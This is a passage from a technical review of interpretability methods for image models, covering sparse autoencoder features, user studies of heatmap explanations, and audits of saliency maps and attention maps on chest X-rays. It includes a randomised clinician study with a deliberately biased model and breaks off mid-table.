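If that is right, researchers should look for better directions instead of studying single units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find such directions easier to understand. For each of 80 units in ResNet-50, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the activations of the unit's layer as sums of ten directions, and compared the unit with the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

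They recruited 481 people for three experiments, using the same two-choice task with photographs. In the first, people scored 83.5 per cent for directions and 78.8 for units. In the second, the researchers made elimination harder by taking the weakly activating references from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. The gap widened, with scores of 85.1 and 76.2 per cent. For a second network, VGG16, the scores were 81.5 and 77.1. As well as being easier to recognise, the directions affected the networks' outputs at least as much as the units did.

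The comparison is somewhat biased towards directions, because the method looked for the most common pattern among photographs that already strongly activated the unit. A direction that fits one pattern will have more consistent top photographs than a unit that responds to several. Finding such directions is the purpose of the method, but it does not show that people could understand a whole layer this way. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a user study on AlexNet also favoured directions, specifically the principal components, which capture as much of the variation in the activations as possible. Together with the rotation test in *Network Dissection*, these results suggest that units are easier to interpret than random directions but harder than well-chosen ones.

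### Sparse autoencoders

Most recent work finds the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns a vector of activations $e$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, most of which are zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild $e$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

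The matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ are learned, and $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Training rewards an accurate copy that uses few nonzero numbers in $z$. Each number in $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction.

In the example with dogs, cars and flowers, the encoder could multiply both activations by 0.71, add them and subtract 0.8. This gives about 0.2 for flowers. A dog or a car alone gives a negative number, which $\sigma$ sets to zero. The encoder therefore produces a feature for flowers that no unit in the original layer provided. The method works less well when many concepts are present at once, because a dog and a car together produce (1, 1), which also activates the feature for flowers.

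Colin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of such features with people. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers, including CLIP and SigLIP, which many vision-language models use as encoders. The SAEs had up to 7,680 features, of which only 38 could be active for any image patch. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly and heatmaps of where it was active in them. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 377 people.

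| Model | Location score (chance 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People located features well above chance in every model. They did best with ViT-B, which was trained on labelled images, and worse with the four general-purpose models of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, yet they located its features worst and agreed least when describing them. A set of pictures can therefore make people confident that they understand a feature when they have little basis for that confidence.

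Features concentrated in small areas were easier to understand than diffuse ones. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's performance is unrelated to how understandable its features are, but six models are too few to establish that. Even a correlation of −0.77 between accuracy at outlining objects and the quality of people's descriptions was not statistically significant. The study didn't test single units, so its results don't show that SAEs made these models easier to understand. The location score treats RISE heatmaps as the correct answer, though the models ranked in broadly the same order with another heatmap method.

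Testing thousands of features on people is expensive, so researchers look for automatic scores. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a score used for language models. A program divides photographs into patches and captions each patch. A language model takes the captions and a feature's activations and describes what the feature seems to detect. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activations for other photographs, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

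Across 27 combinations of image encoder, dataset and type of SAE, the average score was between 0.02 and 0.43, although the SAEs reproduced the original activations almost perfectly. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so the score does depend on the captions. Low scores may still reflect poor captions as much as unclear features. In a survey of 16 people on two features, human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This correlation is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to justify replacing human ratings with automatic ones.

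Other common measures of SAE quality mostly did not agree with this score or with one another. One of them, the monosemanticity score, measures how similar a feature's top photographs are. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that researchers need to compare features with known concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) does this with labels from people.

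People may understand a feature perfectly even if it has no influence on the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that a feature may lack this influence even when the photographs that activate it most strongly form a coherent set, and recommends changing the feature inside the model to test its effect. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that changing features in an image generator can reliably steer the pictures it produces.

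*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* applies the same idea to vision-language models. It feeds a blank white image to the encoder, strengthens one feature and has the language model describe the image. If the description mentions flowers, the feature must have influenced the text, because the image contained none. But a white image with one strong feature is as unusual an input as a synthetic picture. The same feature may have much less influence on the caption of a real photograph, where many other features are also active.

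## Do heatmaps help people judge a model?

Whether a heatmap helps depends on what a person has to do with it. Suppose someone sees a photograph, the caption "a dog catches a frisbee" and a heatmap for "frisbee". An experimenter could ask whether the caption is right, or show maps for several possible captions and ask which caption is right. They could also ask what the model will write for a new photograph, how often it gets frisbees right, or how far the person trusts it. A person can check for a frisbee by looking at the photograph, but to predict the model's captions, including its mistakes, they need to know something about the model, such as that it writes "frisbee" for any dog on grass.

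*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps and sorts their tasks into two groups. In AI-focused tasks, people answer questions about the model, such as what it will predict or whether it has a bias. In image-focused tasks, they use the model's help to answer questions about the picture, such as which species a bird belongs to. Some studies compare people who see heatmaps with people who don't, while others compare people with random guessing, or one kind of heatmap with another. Only the first comparison can show that heatmaps help.

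### Accepting or rejecting a prediction

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation with 950 online participants, 50 in each of 19 studies. Only Grad-CAM explained an ordinary classifier. The other three explanations came from classifiers designed to be interpretable. BagNet scores small regions of the image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap for a class shows the calculation itself. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions of the image with prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs that represent a class.

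In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to judge the explanation instead of checking the name against the picture. Some pictures showed birds from 200 species, which few laypeople can tell apart, and the others showed everyday objects.

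| Explanation | Pictures | Right predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0 | 62.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Objects | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| BagNet | Objects | 66.0 | 64.4 |

On average, participants believed 60 per cent of the wrong predictions. The difference between the last two columns measures what they learned from the explanations, and for Grad-CAM on birds it is only 5 points. If half of all predictions are wrong, someone who believes them at the Grad-CAM rates judges 52.6 per cent correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The same calculation gives 59.8 per cent for ProtoPNet, the best result.

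Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions, even wrong ones. The data don't quite support this, because no group judged predictions without an explanation, and people may accept most of what a computer tells them anyway. Leaving that group out was reasonable, since the classes had no names and people without an explanation would have had nothing to judge. The finding that people could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones doesn't depend on the missing group.

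In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked people to check a classifier's labels for everyday objects and dog breeds. Overall, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training photographs. On the dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone. The heatmaps may not be to blame, since people without them can also make results worse by rejecting a good classifier's correct answers. But according to Müller, heatmaps were no better overall than no explanation, and they made people less accurate on dog photographs subtly altered to fool the classifier. On the everyday objects, people with expertise in AI benefited no more than laypeople did.

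### Does the colour scale matter?

A heatmap might fail because people find it hard to read. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues tested this in *See What I Mean?* (2025) by varying the colours. They asked 455 people to judge whether 16 predictions were right, using heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LRP or LIME. (LIME changes segments of the image and highlights those that affect the output most.) Each person saw maps in three colour scales: one from blue through white to red, Coolwarm, which uses softer blues and reds, and Cividis, which was designed with people with colour-vision deficiency in mind.

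People judged 51.4 per cent of the predictions correctly, with no significant difference between the colours, but their average confidence was 73 per cent. Based on the figures, they probably accepted about 70 per cent of the correct predictions and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found almost the same rates for Grad-CAM on birds.

The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness, were about as accurate as the others, but they felt less confident and found the task more effortful. This gap was larger with Cividis than with the blue, white and red scale, and largest with Coolwarm. Labarta and colleagues take this as a sign that accessible colours can make the problem worse. That is possible, but they tested the gap separately within each scale and did not test whether it differed between scales.

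The study also does not show that colour is unimportant for performance. If people can hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones with any of the maps, making the maps easier to read is unlikely to help. A fairer test would use a task where heatmaps are known to help, such as finding a bias.

### Choosing among four maps

Kim and colleagues' main test, the distinction task, limits the effect of people's readiness to believe explanations. Participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its own explanation but no class name, and had to pick the right one. Finding every sensible-looking map convincing doesn't help with this task, because only one of the four predictions can be right.

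On average, people chose correctly about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, but results varied widely between explanations and kinds of picture. For the two heatmap methods, Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four classes the model itself had predicted. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Heatmap and pictures | True class, model right | True class, model wrong | Model's choice, model right | Model's choice, model wrong |
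|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2 | 26.4 | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6 | 32.0 | 50.4 | 30.0 |
| Grad-CAM, objects | 51.2 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 35.6 |
| BagNet, objects | 38.4 | 26.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |

When the model is right, its choice and the true class are the same, so people score similarly whether they are asked to identify one or the other. When the model was wrong about birds, people shown Grad-CAM maps could still identify its choice 54 per cent of the time, but they found the true class no more often than by guessing. The maps therefore contained information about which class the model favoured, which a user already knows from its output, but did not help people correct its mistakes.

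BagNet always predicts the class whose map has the highest total, so participants only had to pick the reddest of four maps to identify its choice. They succeeded about half the time at best. The maps for a model's leading candidates evidently look much alike, so people struggle to see from them why the model chose one class over another.

When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on everyday objects with the name of the true class visible, most scores fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the name led people to prefer maps that neatly covered the named object, though neat coverage is a poor guide to which prediction is right. In line with this, they found no meaningful relationship between people's choices and how well Grad-CAM's maps located the object.

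### Learning to predict the model

The most encouraging results come from a task that tests whether heatmaps teach people how a classifier behaves. Colin and colleagues used it in their study of 1,150 people, mentioned in the first section. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because a map that gave away the prediction would have let people score perfectly without learning how the classifier works.

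They measured usefulness as a ratio, averaged over the three rounds:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after studying with heatmaps}}{\text{accuracy after studying without heatmaps}}$$

There were three scenarios, each with a choice between two classes:

- A classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this.
- A classifier distinguished two families of plants by details of their leaves that laypeople would be unlikely to notice.
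- A classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to learn when it would go wrong.

The results cover the 723 people who remained after screening, about 30 in each group. The table gives the average percentage of the classifier's outputs that participants predicted correctly.

| Heatmap during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
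| Control, unrelated to the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM's utility for the huskies and wolves is 82.5 / 61.6, or 1.34, which is a large benefit. Control heatmaps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the model, did not help. So people benefited from what Grad-CAM's heatmaps showed about the classifier, not merely from having part of the picture highlighted.

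The best method changed with the task. Plain gradients gave a significant benefit only for the leaves, and Grad-CAM only for the huskies and wolves. None of the methods helped with the foxes. A plausible explanation is that Grad-CAM's coarse map is enough to show that a classifier relies on snow, but the veins and edges of a leaf require finer detail, though the experiment didn't test this.

Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of this failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If a map highlights the snout, and both foxes have similar snouts, people still don't know which feature of the snout matters to the classifier. Low faithfulness did not explain the failure, because some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful in the two scenarios where heatmaps helped. The complexity of the maps did not explain it either.

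This explanation makes sense, but the evidence comes from just three scenarios, which also differed in the classifier and in the kind of mistake it made. A stronger test would use the same classifier throughout and vary only how similar the two classes are.

Heatmaps also didn't help people judge a model that answers questions about images. In 2018, Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people predict what such a model would answer and whether it would be right. Müller reports that heatmaps helped with neither, that the choice of heatmap method made no difference, and that adding heatmaps to the model's confidence scores brought no benefit. The husky result was probably different because a classifier that relies on snow uses one simple cue, which people can learn from 15 examples. A model that answers all kinds of questions may rely on hundreds of cues, so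 a heatmap for one answer may not help people predict the next.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, also report no benefit from heatmaps. They divided 180 psychology students into nine groups and asked them to predict which bird photographs a network would classify correctly. Students who had seen heatmaps made by any of five methods did not differ significantly from those who had seen no explanation. Explanations from the concept-based method TCAV did help, as did those showing how the picture would have to change for the network to give a different output.

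The study's title overstates its findings. None of the five methods tested (CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad) shows a model's attention weights, so the results have little bearing on whether those weights explain a model's predictions, which Jain and Wallace disputed. With about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit from the heatmaps.

### Ratings can point the other way

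In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured both how much people trusted a classifier and how well they judged it. The 166 participants were graduates in information and communication technology, and each saw heatmaps from one of three methods. For each of 12 classes, they looked at three pictures with heatmaps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted whether it would be right about six further pictures. At the end, they rated their trust. Kares and colleagues also scored the heatmaps on seven mathematical measures.

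| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures (%) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

The three ways of evaluating the maps gave different results. Trust did not differ significantly between the methods. People estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. On single pictures, Grad-CAM also beat LIME but not guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures, including deletion, although it fails the randomisation check.

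Grad-CAM's advantage is small, at 2 to 3 points on an error of about 20. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so even the Grad-CAM group may have learned nothing useful from its maps. Kares and colleagues looked for mathematical measures that could replace experiments with people, but most were unrelated to people's accuracy or related to it in the wrong direction. The most promising measure was the share of a map's total score that lay on the object. For two of the three methods, people's estimates tended to be better when this share was higher, but with only 12 classes, one or two unusual ones could produce such a pattern.

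Ratings of heatmaps can be misleading. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed how they trained a classifier to make its gradient heatmaps cleaner. They then asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps from an ordinary classifier and from the new one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' agreement with the statement that they trusted the classification rose from 2.02 with the ordinary classifier to 3.14 with the new one. But the new classifier was less accurate. On CIFAR-10, one of the two datasets in the user study, it was right about 80.8 per cent of unaltered pictures, compared with about 90.9 per cent for the ordinary classifier. The results on the other dataset were similar.

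The new classifier is much harder to fool with tiny changes to the picture, but the students couldn't see this advantage in the maps. In their comments, they praised the cleaner maps for matching the object better and containing less noise. The study is good evidence that people prefer such maps, but the students had no task with right or wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues similarly found that people valued explanations that had barely helped them notice errors. They asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to the model with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one, such as driving. After participants learned their own scores, their average rating of how well they understood the explanations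 fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

### The pattern across 68 studies

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. Heatmaps improved people's performance in 26, had no effect in 33 and made it worse in 14. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study can report a benefit in one condition and harm in another. The counts don't measure the size of the effects. Müller included studies regardless of quality, and only about half of the 68 reported statistical tests of people's performance. The variation in results between tasks is therefore more informative than the totals.

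In AI-focused tasks, heatmaps helped most consistently when people were looking for bugs and biases, as in Colin and colleagues' test with huskies and wolves. The evidence for this is a little weaker than the list of studies suggests, because one of them, Adebayo and colleagues' experiment on selling animal classifiers, had no group without heatmaps. Heatmaps also helped people learn a successful strategy, such as how a classifier tells leaves apart, but they did not help people understand why a model confuses two classes that look alike.

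Heatmaps rarely helped people classify images, whether the task was easy or hard. The few benefits mostly came from studies that compared people with random guessing. The one clear exception was in teaching, where people who got heatmaps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories did better in a later test. A heatmap can show a beginner which part of a bird to look at, and the beginner can keep using that knowledge without the model.

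The effect also depends on whether the model's prediction is right. Heatmaps helped people judge the model mostly when the prediction was wrong, but helped them judge the picture only when the prediction was right. One proposed reason for the first result is that people assume a model will find the same things easy as they do, and a map with a strange bright area corrects that assumption. When people judge the picture, a map can direct them to useful evidence if the prediction is right, but can make a mistake look convincing if it is wrong.

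Users don't know in advance which predictions are wrong, so the overall effect of heatmaps depends on how often the model errs. Suppose heatmaps raise people's accuracy on an image-focused task by 5 points when the model is right and lower it by 10 points when it is wrong. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, people's accuracy rises by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 points. In an experiment that uses equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, as many do, the same heatmaps lower it by 2.5 points. An average score from such an experiment can't be applied directly to everyday use, so studies need to report the results for right and wrong predictions separately.

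Müller found, surprisingly, that the quality of the maps made little difference. In one study, people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and deliberately distorted heatmaps, so they were probably not using either kind. In another, maps that highlighted sensible regions led people to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. In a third, heatmaps made people agree more often with predictions the model was unsure of and less often with those it was confident about, the opposite of what a user needs.

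Plain heatmaps did worse in 76 per cent of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or with different kinds of explanation. Some of this may be because researchers were testing their own techniques, since about half of the publications in the review used their user study to support a new one. But every study that combined heatmaps with information about concepts or similar examples found the combination more helpful than heatmaps alone. This fits Colin and colleagues' suggestion that people need to know what the model detected as well as where.

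### Evidence that people can check for themselves

Fok and Weld (2023), cited in Müller's review, argue that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the answer. Heatmaps seldom do this. For example, a bright patch on a bird's wing doesn't show a layperson the bird's species. A marked line in a document can help because the user can read it.

In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026) built a model on this idea. It takes an image of a page and a question, such as "What is the name of the University?". It makes a heatmap of the regions relevant to the question, then uses the heatmap to draw a box around the predicted location of the answer. The better of its two versions crops the page to that box, enlarges the crop and generates the answer from the crop alone.

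Seventeen people tested the explanations on 204 examples in total. They recognised 88 per cent of the model's right answers as right and 91 per cent of its wrong answers as wrong. In another part of the test, they saw only the explanation and answered the question themselves. They were correct 88 per cent of the time when the model had been right, but only 15 per cent of the time when it had been wrong, so an unhelpful box was a good warning of an error. These results are far better than those for heatmaps in *HIVE*, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

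The box differs from an ordinary heatmap in two ways. A dark region in a Grad-CAM map may still have affected the output, but nothing outside the box can reach the step that generates the answer, so the box is sufficient for the answer by design. The rest of the page still influences where the model draws the box. The box also contains words that a person can compare with the answer, which may explain most of the benefit. A heatmap that happened to mark the right line might help someone check the answer almost as well, even if it were not faithful.

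The test was small, and its main results don't include a group that saw the page and the answer without the box. People can also check an answer by reading the whole page, so it is unclear how much the box improved their accuracy or how much time it saved. On the larger of two datasets, the model answered only 61 per cent of questions exactly right, compared with 80 per cent for a model without the restriction, though that model also processed the page in finer detail.

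Captions are harder to check this way. A crop around a disc would let a person confirm the word "frisbee", but not whether the dog caught it.

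## Do heatmaps on medical images help clinicians?

Researchers can test heatmaps more rigorously on medical images than on photographs of birds or dogs, because radiologists can outline the disease on an X-ray for comparison. The users are also experts, so they should notice when a heatmap highlights something medically irrelevant. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study about software for chest X-rays, radiologists named the heatmap as one of the software's most essential features. One said it boosted his confidence "because I can see what it saw".

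### Early benchmarks

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on classifiers that detect pneumonia or pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung). They scored each map on how much of the radiologist-marked area it highlighted and how little it highlighted elsewhere, with 1 as a perfect score. For comparison, they averaged the marked areas of earlier patients into a single mask and used that mask for every new patient.

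| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average mask for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that did significantly better than the average mask, which contains no information about the patient or the classifier. For pneumonia, the other seven methods did worse than the mask. A heatmap over the lungs can therefore look sensible merely because disease usually appears there.

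Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights and passed a method if this changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient did. This may be an easy standard to meet, because chest X-rays look much alike. XRAI still failed. Guided backpropagation passed, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' version of the test. Arun and colleagues also compared maps from two networks trained in the same way. For pneumothorax, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, where 1 means identical, so a patient's heatmap can depend heavily on which copy of the network a hospital uses. The maps could still be faithful, because the two networks may rely on different evidence.

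A larger comparison followed in 2022, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, it aimed to measure how accurately seven methods locate disease. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others marked the same images as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its brightest point fell inside the outline 29 per cent less often than the point a radiologist chose. The gap was widest for small findings and complicated shapes, which a 14 by 14 grid can hardly represent. The researchers acknowledged they couldn't tell whether the maps or the classifiers were at fault.

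Deliberately altering the image avoids that ambiguity. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype's accuracy (measured by AUC) fell by 8.6 per cent while its heatmap stayed the same. Experts had difficulty identifying the altered images, so they would have had little warning from either the X-ray or the heatmap.

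### An audit of medical vision-language models

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Binesh Sadanandan and Vahid Behzadan tested models that answer questions such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. Three were versions of MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google. One was the original, and the other two were trained further, one in five layers and the other in all 34, to answer more consistently when a question was reworded. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, and two models made for chest X-rays, LLaVA-RAD and CheXagent. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers, explained with Grad-CAM, served as controls.

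The first test used 637 X-rays from the PadChest dataset, in which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged the attention over all heads in layers 10 to 20, kept the brightest tenth of the map and measured how well it covered the box. The original MedGemma scored 0.037 for the true box, 0.042 for a shifted box, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for a random box far from the finding. The margin of error for the true box reaches 0.044, so the map may mark the finding as well as it marks the shifted box, but there is no evidence that it marks the finding better. Raw attention often favours the borders of an image, which may explain why the distant boxes scored highest.

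The second test used 643 outlines from CheXlocalize, a dataset from the 2022 comparison with radiologists. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried raw attention, attention rollout, gradient-weighted attention and a method related to Grad-CAM. None of the maps from the vision-language models had more than 22 per cent of its total score inside the outline.

These two tests measure plausibility, since they compare the maps with what radiologists marked. The third test concerns faithfulness. The researchers divided the X-ray into 256 patches, covered one at a time and recorded the change in the margin $m$ by which the model preferred its answer:

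$$\delta = m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{occluded}}$$

A positive $\delta$ means the patch supported the answer. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between these effects and the attention weights. The table also gives the share of each map that fell inside the radiologist's box.

| Model | Correlation of attention with $\delta$ | Occlusion map inside the box | Attention map inside the box |
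|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, five layers trained further | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers trained further | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

The negative correlations are statistically significant but very weak. Even at −0.168, the two rankings share only about 3 per cent of their variation. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. The attention maps therefore give almost no information about which patches affected the answer, but there is little reason to think that they systematically mark the wrong ones.

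The shares inside the box are more informative. MedGemma's answers depended on the marked area considerably more than its attention maps suggest, so a radiologist looking at those maps might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the finding. Qwen3-VL had the opposite problem. A fifth of its attention lay in the box, but only 3 per cent of the effect of covering patches did, so its attention map would look more reassuring than it should. (The researchers used a coarser grid of 64 patches for Qwen3-VL to save memory, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others.)

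LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, but this does not show that its attention map is good. The model gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1 per cent of the time, and covering patches had almost no effect. A rank correlation ignores the size of effects. If covering three patches changed the margin by 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0001, and their attention weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the correlation would be 1 although none of the patches mattered. A faithful explanation of most LLaVA-RAD answers would have to attribute them to the question rather than to any part of the image.

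Other heatmap methods did no better. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared them with the size of each effect, ignoring its sign. For the MedGemma models, attention rollout, gradient-weighted attention and integrated gradients had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28. RISE had a correlation of about 0.01, which they attribute to the models barely responding when random parts of the image are masked.

If hiding many patches at random hardly affects a model, hiding one will usually have a tiny effect, so the occlusion maps' ranking of patches may be largely noise. Hiding a single patch can also miss redundant evidence, as in the example of the two dogs. An enlarged heart spans many patches and remains visible when one is greyed out. Noise would pull the correlations towards zero, so a better occlusion test might find a stronger correlation, positive or negative.

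CheXagent doesn't provide attention maps, so the researchers compared covering the radiologist's whole box with covering a random region of the same size. The two had no clearly different effect on PadChest, but on VinDr-CXR covering the box reduced the margin by 0.57 more than covering the random region. A medical model can therefore use the right region on one set of X-rays but not on another.

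### What the comparison with classifiers rests on

Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that the tests are sound because the two classifiers passed all three. Their published results don't support this, because neither the occlusion table nor the PadChest box results include any classifiers. The claim therefore rests mainly on the outlines in CheXlocalize.

On those outlines, the difference between the classifier and MedGemma maps is small. One classifier's Grad-CAM maps had 20.9 per cent of their score inside the outline, compared with 21.4 per cent for the best MedGemma maps. The brightest point on that classifier's maps was inside the outline 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for raw attention in the MedGemma version with all layers trained further.

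Because findings tend to occur in similar places, the researchers also compared each result with that of shuffled maps. Both classifiers did significantly better than their shuffled maps on every measure. The strongest MedGemma maps also beat shuffled ones on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings. On a measure of how well the map ranks pixels inside the outline above the rest, the gap over shuffled maps was 0.074 for one classifier and 0.107 for one version of MedGemma, which contradicts the paper's statement that both classifiers had larger gaps than MedGemma.

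The only other evidence on the controls comes from an insertion test. One classifier scored 0.690 when its heatmap set the insertion order and 0.666 when the order was random, a gain of 0.024. For the vision-language models, the two scores differed by at most 0.024 in either direction, so the classifier's gain only matched the top of their range.

The audit is therefore good evidence that these averaged attention maps don't show what the medical models' answers depended on. It doesn't rule out that maps from a few well-chosen heads would show this, since averaging would hide them. It is also weak evidence that Grad-CAM on a classifier does better.

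### Biased models and 457 clinicians

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap can protect patients only if clinicians act on it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients' respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw the model's predictions with heatmaps and 231 saw the predictions alone.

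Each clinician reviewed nine cases, the first two without AI. Some of the later predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, rather than the lungs.

The table combines the average accuracy without AI with the changes that the University of Michigan and McKnight's Senior Living report.

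| Help given to clinicians | Prediction alone (%) | Prediction and heatmap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0 | not applicable |
| Accurate model | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7 | 63.9 |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Heatmaps recovered only about two of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study doesn't rule out a small benefit, but clinicians who saw the heatmaps were still far less accurate than with no AI.

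The result is surprising because the biased model's heatmaps marked features outside the lungs, and clinicians know that bone density isn't a sign of pneumonia. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 per cent of the participants didn't know a model could be systematically biased, and that the researchers think more training or explanations in words might help. But awareness alone may not be enough. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds, a warning about spurious cues didn't change the median rating from people who saw heatmaps.

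According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study could review the model's logic, but most of the harm remained.

### When the marked region is medically right

Another randomised experiment, in 2022, tested the effect of expert-quality explanations. Radiologists prepared both the advice and the explanations, and the experimenters presented them as the output of an AI system. The 220 participants were US physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays and received correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. Half of the experiment used local explanations, which were boxes around the relevant part of the X-ray. The other half used global explanations,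 which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes (%) | Accuracy with a typical example (%) |
|---|---|---|
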